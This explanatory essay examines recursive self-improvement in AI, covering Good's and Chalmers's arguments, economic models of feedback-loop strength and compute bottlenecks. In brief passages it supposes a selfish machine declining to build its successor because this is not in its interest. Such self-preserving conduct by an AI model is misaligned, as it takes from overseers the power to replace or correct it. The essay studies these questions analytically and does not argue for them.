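# What a self-improvement feedback loop in AI requires, and whether private developers have reason to build it

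## What is a self-improvement feedback loop in AI?

A self-improvement feedback loop in AI, often called recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help to produce better ones still. The idea dates back to at least the early 1960s, but it remained speculative for decades because AI systems could do very little of the work of AI research. They now do a good deal of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of help will lead to a process that speeds itself up, and about what could stop it.

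### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, and the companies that train such models are called frontier developers. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers. A training program adjusts those numbers until the network predicts text well, then adjusts them further by rewarding good work on set tasks. Anthropic divides the human labour into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Development also requires training data and computing power, or "compute", which comes from large numbers of specialised chips.

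Developers use those chips in three ways, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* tracks for the largest companies. They use experimental compute to test ideas, such as a change to the network, on small models before trying them on a large one. They use training compute for the final run, which produces the finished model, and inference compute to run that model for customers and their own staff.

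The final training run is a small part of the cost of AI research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe it as the last step of a long search, after experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material that models write) and the training of models that are never released. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Working from press reports of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent roughly $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

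Much of that search aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means using less computing power to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a model to match it by a factor of about 700.

AI can help at each of these points. A model can write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result. It can generate training data or grade another model's answers. It can also help fix problems that interrupt training. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer used Claude to investigate and had a confirmed fix in about two hours. AI can also look for ways to run finished models with less computing power, which frees chips for other work. AI does worst at choosing what to work on. Claude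 could match or beat skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else had specified, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in its judgement about goals.

Together, these contributions form a loop. A better training method yields a more capable model from the same chips, and researchers use that model to help find the next method. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. In a slower loop, more capable models bring in revenue that buys more chips.

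### Good's argument, and the word "unquestionably"

The classic argument that such a loop would run away comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations drop this proviso, but Gizmodo reprints it.

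Good had used the same adverb three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, go on to one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, reach the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. The essay is nonetheless more careful than the famous sentence. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it, and that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. (His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.)

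Good's premises establish that the machine *could* design a better one, but not how much better, or how hard the step after that would be. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument as a chain in which each system creates a more intelligent successor. He found that its most crucial assumption was what he called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the level rises more than tenfold after 25 generations. Chalmers illustrated the opposite case with a 10% gain that leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total then never gets much beyond 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. In both cases each machine designs a better machine, as Good said, but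 only the first case is an explosion.

Chalmers found the thesis fairly plausible. Even among humans, he argued, a modest difference in ability can separate someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it compares people who face the same problems, whereas each generation of machines would face the problems that the previous one had failed to solve. Cunningham and colleagues single out Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason. If ideas become harder to find, or if a scarce input limits the loop, an explosion may not follow. Chalmers also conceded that an argument which succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so the conclusion needs a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

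Proponents of the explosion have accepted that the question is quantitative. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

### Loop, automation, acceleration, singularity

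People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different claims, and evidence for a weak one often passes for evidence for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that a feedback loop exists, meaning that a system's output today becomes part of its input tomorrow. Cunningham and colleagues say that most technologies arguably have this property, and that AI has had it for a long time. For example, engineers use old computers to design new ones. The shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is also a feedback loop.

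AI R&D automation means handing the work of AI research and development to AI systems, in part or in full. Some writers keep the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation. Anthropic, for example, uses it for a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. The company had not built such a system by mid-2026 and did not regard one as inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues speak of "automatability" when AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Research that is automatable in this sense may still not be fully automated, because a company might go on employing researchers if it is slow to reorganise or if regulation requires it.

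Acceleration in AI is self-sustaining if a developer that stopped hiring and bought no more chips would still see its models improve by a larger percentage each year than the year before. Steady doubling would not qualify, because the percentage gain stays the same. Fast progress in the industry today is not much evidence of self-sustaining acceleration by itself, since staff numbers at frontier developers have been growing two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips more than threefold, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. In their account, whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how strong the feedback loops are. Partial automation could in principle make the loops strong enough, and even full automation might not. In a rough calculation from September 2026, they estimate that the loops are still too weak but getting stronger.

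A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who later marked the article obsolete. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AI systems running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics rules out infinite growth, as Chalmers says, but the process might still carry speed and intelligence far past the human level before it reached a physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, while Chalmers and most others use it for a very rapid rise in capability driven by the feedback loop, with or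 without a limit. People also use "singularity" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences.

### What the process needs

Chalmers set out three conditions for an intelligence explosion. First, some capacity has to amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Second, increases in that capacity have to bring increases in others. An explosion in programming skill would be much less interesting if scientific or social problem-solving did not improve too, and Cunningham and colleagues model such a "narrow" acceleration, in which algorithms advance rapidly but the wider economy does not. Third, somebody or something has to use these capacities.

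Chalmers calls anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones a "defeater". Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. He observed that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or something similar, but he expected foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of machines, which would probably also find new ways to exploit them.

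In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which became a book chapter in 2012, the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel assumed that a machine of roughly human intelligence already exists and understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. They then examined, one at a time, the shortages that might keep it from reaching 100 or 1,000 times the human level. They took their list of shortages from the futurist Anders Sandberg.

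| Possible limit | Why Loosemore and Goertzel thought it would not hold |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Such a machine would attract government and corporate money in any economic climate |
| Slow experiments | Laboratories run short of scientists before they reach the limits of nature, and more scientists would find faster methods |
| Complexity of the software | The machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
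| Demand for hardware | If the first system needs a supercomputer, copying it will be slow, but only in the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Many systems can work on separate parts of the problem, and there is room to raise clock speed first |
| Delays from the speed of light | Nerve signals are so slow that electronics could allow a thousandfold speedup |

Some of these replies have held up better than others. Investment did arrive. But the replies on software, bandwidth and the speed of light all depend on faster hardware, which somebody has to design, manufacture and power, and Cunningham and colleagues count a shortage of compute among the main things that could hold the loop back. On experiments, Loosemore and Goertzel argued that it would be an odd coincidence if research had hit the limit on scientists and the limit on experiments at the same moment. An AI developer, however, should expect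 to be short of both at once. Its experiments run on chips, and it pays for chips and researchers out of one budget, so a sensible manager shifts money between them until another dollar does about as much good on either. If artificial researchers suddenly became abundant, the company would be short of chips.

The futurist Peter Bishop raised a different doubt in a reply printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter. People might build an intelligent machine, especially a neural network, without understanding how it works, and then the machine might not understand itself either. This doubt applies to today's systems, which are neural networks. It may matter less than Bishop supposed, because a good deal of AI research gets by without deep understanding. Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Bishop also complained, correctly,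 that nobody had said how fast "explosive" is. Loosemore and Goertzel were willing to call even a century-long climb an explosion of sorts, which makes their claim that an explosion is "probable" easier to defend but less informative for anyone who has to prepare.

Chalmers judged motivation the most likely source of defeaters, though he thought it far from obvious that there would be any. People may decline to build the successor system, or others may stop them by legal, financial or military means, though perhaps not for ever. The machines may also decline, like Good's selfish one, because their designers made them so or because they see that a successor is not in their interest. Loosemore and Goertzel instead expected governments to spare no effort to succeed before their rivals. Chalmers heard much the same from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the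 United States would not block such research, since that would only raise the chance of a foreign power succeeding first. Anthropic expressed a similar worry from within the industry in 2026, writing that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one which merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Chalmers treated disinclination and prevention together, but they depend on different people. Developers choose what to build, and governments and voters can try to change that choice or the resources behind it. This leaves three questions. Can the loop run, given the returns to research and the supply of chips, data and judgement? If it can, will companies build it? And can the public influence either?

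## When would the loop speed itself up, and when would it fade?

Economists have a standard way to tell whether a feedback loop will speed itself up or fade. It starts from Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, in which people do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues extend that model step by step to research in which AI takes part.

### Research by people alone

Write A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of researchers. In Jones's model,

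yearly gain in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where δ is a constant for how productive the researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. The number β is greater than zero, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

The exponent on A matters most. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in the yearly gain when A rises by 1%. If the exponent is 0.5 and A quadruples, the yearly gain only doubles, so the percentage growth rate halves. Progress continues, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling unless somebody keeps hiring. If the exponent is exactly 1, the gain rises in proportion to A and growth is steadily exponential. Above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without new hiring. Cunningham and colleagues describe these three regimes as fizzling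 out, a knife-edge and self-sustaining acceleration.

Economists have found exponents well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put the exponent below 1 when they exclude help from AI.

### Research with AI in it

Once AI contributes, a better algorithm also helps by a longer route: it makes models more capable, and more capable models do more research. To get the strength of a route, multiply the elasticities along it. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable add 0.2% to yearly progress, the route is worth 0.4. Progress accelerates by itself when the routes together exceed 1:

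direct effect of A on progress + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1

With a direct effect of 0.5, a route that adds 0.4 brings the total to 0.9. Growth still slows, but more gradually than it would without AI. If the route added 0.6, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

The direct effect is hard to observe, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the inequality. They assume that staff, experiments and AI labour combine into a single quantity, research effort. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides, and then dividing by what is left on the right, gives

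return to research × effort added by capability × capability added by algorithms > 1

The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the percentage by which a permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. When progress has been steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and outsiders can at least estimate both rates. The strength of the loop is the product of all three factors.

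### A loop strength of 0.56

In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff and chips have both grown at roughly that pace. Since the two growth rates are equal, the return to research is about 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5 on the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use. (Rescaling the index would change this number and the "effort" factor in opposite directions, leaving their product the same.) If better algorithms raise capability as much as the equivalent extra compute does, the loop passes the threshold when each ECI point adds more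 than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

The available evidence points to less than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 16 points below Opus 4.8, and studies from that time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, which makes the strength of the loop 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

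Suppose a developer permanently raises its research effort by 10%. With a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency ends up 10% higher than it would have been. The better models then add 5.6% to research effort, which in time adds another 5.6% to efficiency. Later rounds add 3.2%, then 1.8%, and so on. The gains add up to about 23%, so the loop multiplies the original gain by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, before it fades.

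While a company keeps adding people and chips, the same multiplier applies to its rate of progress, which settles at 2.3 times the rate those inputs would produce without the loop. The multiplier rises steeply as the loop's strength nears the threshold, reaching 5 at a strength of 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. A developer could therefore see large speed-ups from a loop that would die out if hiring and chip purchases stopped.

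### How much of this is guesswork

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. Even the 6.5, which they regard as the best-measured of the three factors, depends on treating better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. Some research suggests instead that algorithmic advances have helped mainly in very large training runs. If so, they would do less for a developer whose compute stopped growing.

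The return to research is shakier. No outsider knows how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and inference. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumes. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more, partly because some cover only the initial training on text and others the whole development process. Here is the same calculation with the range of estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, keeping everything else fixed:

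| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effort each ECI point must add | Loop strength at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate carries the loop past the threshold on its own.

The least certain number is the effort that capability adds, for which Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would halve the loop strength to 0.28. Human labour is also only one part of research effort, so speeding up engineers does not increase total effort by the same factor. But a recent rise can be lost in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each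 of those would have been worth about 15%, and the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is increasing, so their calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak on average since early 2025 than that it is too weak today.

### Do harder ideas defeat the loop?

We cannot tell from a calibration to current use what would happen if AI did all the research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the explosion would probably not happen even then, mainly because good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and for less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry used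 far more labour and capital to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thinks replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the problems are harder whoever works on them. Even a small decline in each round of self-improvement would compound into a very large one over many rounds.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson include this difficulty in their model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and still find an explosion plausible. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers, L in Jones's equation, is the number of AI copies that the company's chips can run. Doubling software efficiency, A, doubles that number, so L is proportional to A and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the return to research is above 1. This can happen even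 if research productivity is falling. It depends only on whether software has improved faster than research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference from historical growth rates as the conventional model, though its title refers to a complication, which is that researchers cannot do all their work in parallel.

In Thorstad's own example, ideas became much harder to find, but the return on research effort was still around five. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. At a constant rate of progress, that means research effort grew eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors.

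Eth and Davidson rely mostly on language models to estimate how fast AI software improves. One analysis found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (uncertainty range 5 to 14 months), not counting improvements that developers make after the initial training. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a halving time between the two, 6 months, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown.

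However, the number of researchers is a poor measure of research effort, because those researchers also had rapidly growing stocks of chips for their experiments. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to people may be due to the chips. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and chips and get a return of about 1, which under full automation is almost exactly the border between a loop that fades and one that speeds itself up.

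Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, with chess and Go ratings among the examples. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to discount those two. These ratings measure the logarithm of a player's strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, it makes more sense to ask how much research a gain in capability makes possible.

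Thorstad's objection to using local evidence for a global claim is stronger. Thorstad was responding to Chalmers, who cited the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, and says this gap shows at most a high return at one early moment, before anyone had made the easy improvements. The same limit applies to a decade of data on language models. A return above 1 over that decade makes acceleration at the start of full automation more likely, but it cannot show that the return would stay above 1 while capability grew a thousandfold.

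### Many weak researchers or a few strong ones

Eth and Davidson also assume in their model that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models.

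Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead splits AI research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. Progress can raise *capability*, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, or *efficiency*, the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency rises, AI labour becomes abundant, but the project still has to wait for the tasks that only people can do. If only capability rises, the project has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The return on each kind of progress must exceed 1, however high the other return is.

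Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Random draws from the uncertainty in each input produced an explosion 49% of the time. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

This is compatible with a loop strength of 0.56, because a loop can be below the threshold now and still be on course to cross it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has recently been, with AI doing part of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks where it would end up if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued indefinitely. The 49% is probably on the high side in one respect, because the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for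 training or experiments. The finding about efficiency looks more reliable, especially since it agrees with the table above, where most of the disagreement depends on the speed of algorithmic progress.

### Spurts, and gains that stay narrow

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this leads to what they call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was. Even if AI made that process free, the total would only halve. From then on, progress depends on the part that AI cannot improve. (Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms in general.)

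Spurts also end when they reach natural limits. If the low-level code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's theoretical capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, as in cutting the cost of running a finished model, and smaller ones where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

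Even a lasting acceleration might not spread beyond the abilities the loop needs, which are those that help to find better algorithms. These *narrow* capabilities can accelerate while *broad* ones, which produce value in the wider economy, lag behind, for instance because data for practical work are scarce. The line between them would be blurred, since progress on tasks with checkable answers would also reach mathematics and much of programming. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They add that it might become broad if a system that is only good at optimisation discovered, for example, a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

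### Revenue and chips

The analysis so far has held the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. In reality, the slower loop through revenue operates at the same time, and that revenue pays for data as well as chips. At a very large scale this loop involves the whole economy, but a single company's revenue is enough to produce a version of it.

Adding this loop makes the condition easier to meet. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops have to sum to more than 1. If software contributes 0.56, the economic loops have to supply more than 0.44. On the same scale, and counting only training compute, each ECI point would need to bring in about 7% more money for chips. That is not outlandish in an industry whose revenue has been roughly tripling every year. But AI companies pay for much of their computing with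 investors' money, and nobody has measured how much of their growth comes from capability itself. The calculation also assumes that extra money buys proportionally more chips, without driving up their price.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general theory. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. This held even with bottlenecks, as long as automation moved fast enough. The low 5% figure suggests that the loop need not depend on software alone. But the simulation assumes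 full automation of software research, and it is not obvious when or whether that will happen.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does the research: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, and the paper draws on related work by two of the same economists. The loops that look more likely to work are also slower, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a company can put a better algorithm to use within months.

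### What it would take to reach a singularity

If the exponent on A stays above 1 permanently, the equations give a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. A curve of this kind has given a wrong date before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution (2026)* describes how, in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and demographers expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

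In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn the condition into a test that companies and regulators could run. If capability I starts at I₀ and grows at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p greater than 1, it becomes infinite within a time of I₀^(1 − p) / (a(p − 1)). With I₀ = 1, a = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, that time is four years. If p is at most 1 and a stays bounded, capability cannot become infinite in finite time. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate p from benchmark scores and to calculate upper limits on growth from power supply and data bandwidth.

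The theorems are standard mathematics, but their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. The theorems predict a singularity only if the inequality holds at every level of capability above some point, which no finite series of benchmark scores can establish. Even a slope above 1 at every level is not enough. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows at the rate A × log A. Its elasticity is always above 1, but it never becomes infinite in finite time because the excess over 1 keeps shrinking. Jafari and colleagues allow for this in their formal results by requiring a gap that does not shrink toward zero, which is even harder to observe.

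Their measure of capability causes a deeper problem. Their standard scale records how far a model's errors have fallen towards a minimum that no model can get below. Unless someone has set that minimum too high, capability on this scale cannot become infinite, whatever AI does. Contrary to their claim, p also depends on how one scales the underlying errors. If a quantity grows exponentially, its p is 1, but its logarithm rises by the same amount every year and has a p of 0.

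Physical limits alone don't rule out a runaway either. A limit on electricity caps the amount of processing, but the theorem rules out a runaway only if the improvement a system gets from each unit of processing also grows at most roughly in proportion to its capability. People who expect an explosion in software reject that assumption. The framework shows which assumptions lead to which outcome, but it can't be used to certify that a given data centre is safe.

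Ord's main objection applies to all these equations, including those of Jones and Davidson. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can contribute only after it has been designed, trained and put to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If every generation takes six months, there are only twenty in a decade. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot become infinite by any date.

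A singularity therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time must fall towards zero fast enough. Halving it each time is sufficient, as in the doublings of computing speed that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled in 1985, about a decade before Yudkowsky's version. A sequence of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on falls too slowly, because those times add up to infinity. The only other requirement is that capability grows without limit, and the gains need not get bigger for that to happen. Ord points out that a loop that adds less and less each time still becomes infinite in a finite time if its generation times shrink just fast enough, while one that makes fantastic leaps does not if its generation times shrink slightly too slowly.

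In practice, generation times almost certainly have a lower limit. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of things to improve. Eth and Davidson assume continuous growth as a simplification, and they point out that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. That would reduce the generation time, but not to zero.

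If each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects growth in an explosion to start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI takes over the work and generations get shorter. Once generations can get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability nears some limit. Elasticity measured during the acceleration would be above 1, but we couldn't infer from it how much further growth would accelerate, because that depends on how short a generation can become. Measuring elasticity today, whether the result is above or below 1, is therefore not enough to determine whether an explosion will happen later.

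A fast loop could still do harm. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then accelerated no further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

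## Which technical inputs could hold the loop back?

Ten times as many researchers would not make AI research ten times faster if they all had to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A shortage slows the loop most when the scarce input is a *complement* to AI labour, meaning that neither is much use without the other. It matters less when the two are *substitutes*, because more AI labour can then make up for the shortage. A loop that starts above the threshold can therefore drop below it later if AI labour becomes abundant while one of its complements stays scarce.

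### Chips for experiments

Researchers can substitute their own effort for some compute by designing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller size, or dropping the ideas that look least promising. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test an idea at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce this disagreement to one number, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

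Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does, and the number of chips is fixed. What the loop then needs in order to accelerate depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | A return to research above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | A return above 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's share of research spending |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as research advances |

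Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, since it would let human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI. Even the middle case would require a return above 3, because Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at about two-thirds. Their growth figures for OpenAI imply a return of about 0.96.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the estimate was 2.58. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

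Another estimate differed only in assuming that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the latest models, whatever amount of compute that takes. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A buyer who spends a larger share on something as its relative price rises probably can't do without it, and under this assumption the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

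The same data on companies, wages and chips lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether one counts compute or near-frontier experiments, and neither estimate is solid. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of these experiments never changed. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also less robust than the estimate of 2.58 suggests. When they calculated compute prices another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold for substitutes.

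A commenter on Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while labour had grown perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit in that time, but neither did. Davidson replied that this was "pretty compelling" evidence against the simple model, but less powerful if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. That qualification seems right, because compute and the size of frontier models grew together, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may have changed much less than its compute did.

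Better extrapolation could relieve the shortage. A company that can predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-time increase in the number of experiments. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistical analysis of messy company data will settle the matter, so they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each achieves. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck. But a full test needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

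### Gains that appear only at large scale

Experiments on past algorithmic progress give reason to doubt that a loop could run on a fixed number of chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations behind that number. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to do equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have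 predicted 21.7.

Much of the missing progress appeared in comparisons of larger models. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to 2023 training budgets gives an early Transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, multiplies this by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. The remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that total comes from the Transformer and the better balance, which both help mainly at large scale.

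This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it would magnify a small error in either slope. Still, the two changes kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% in either direction.

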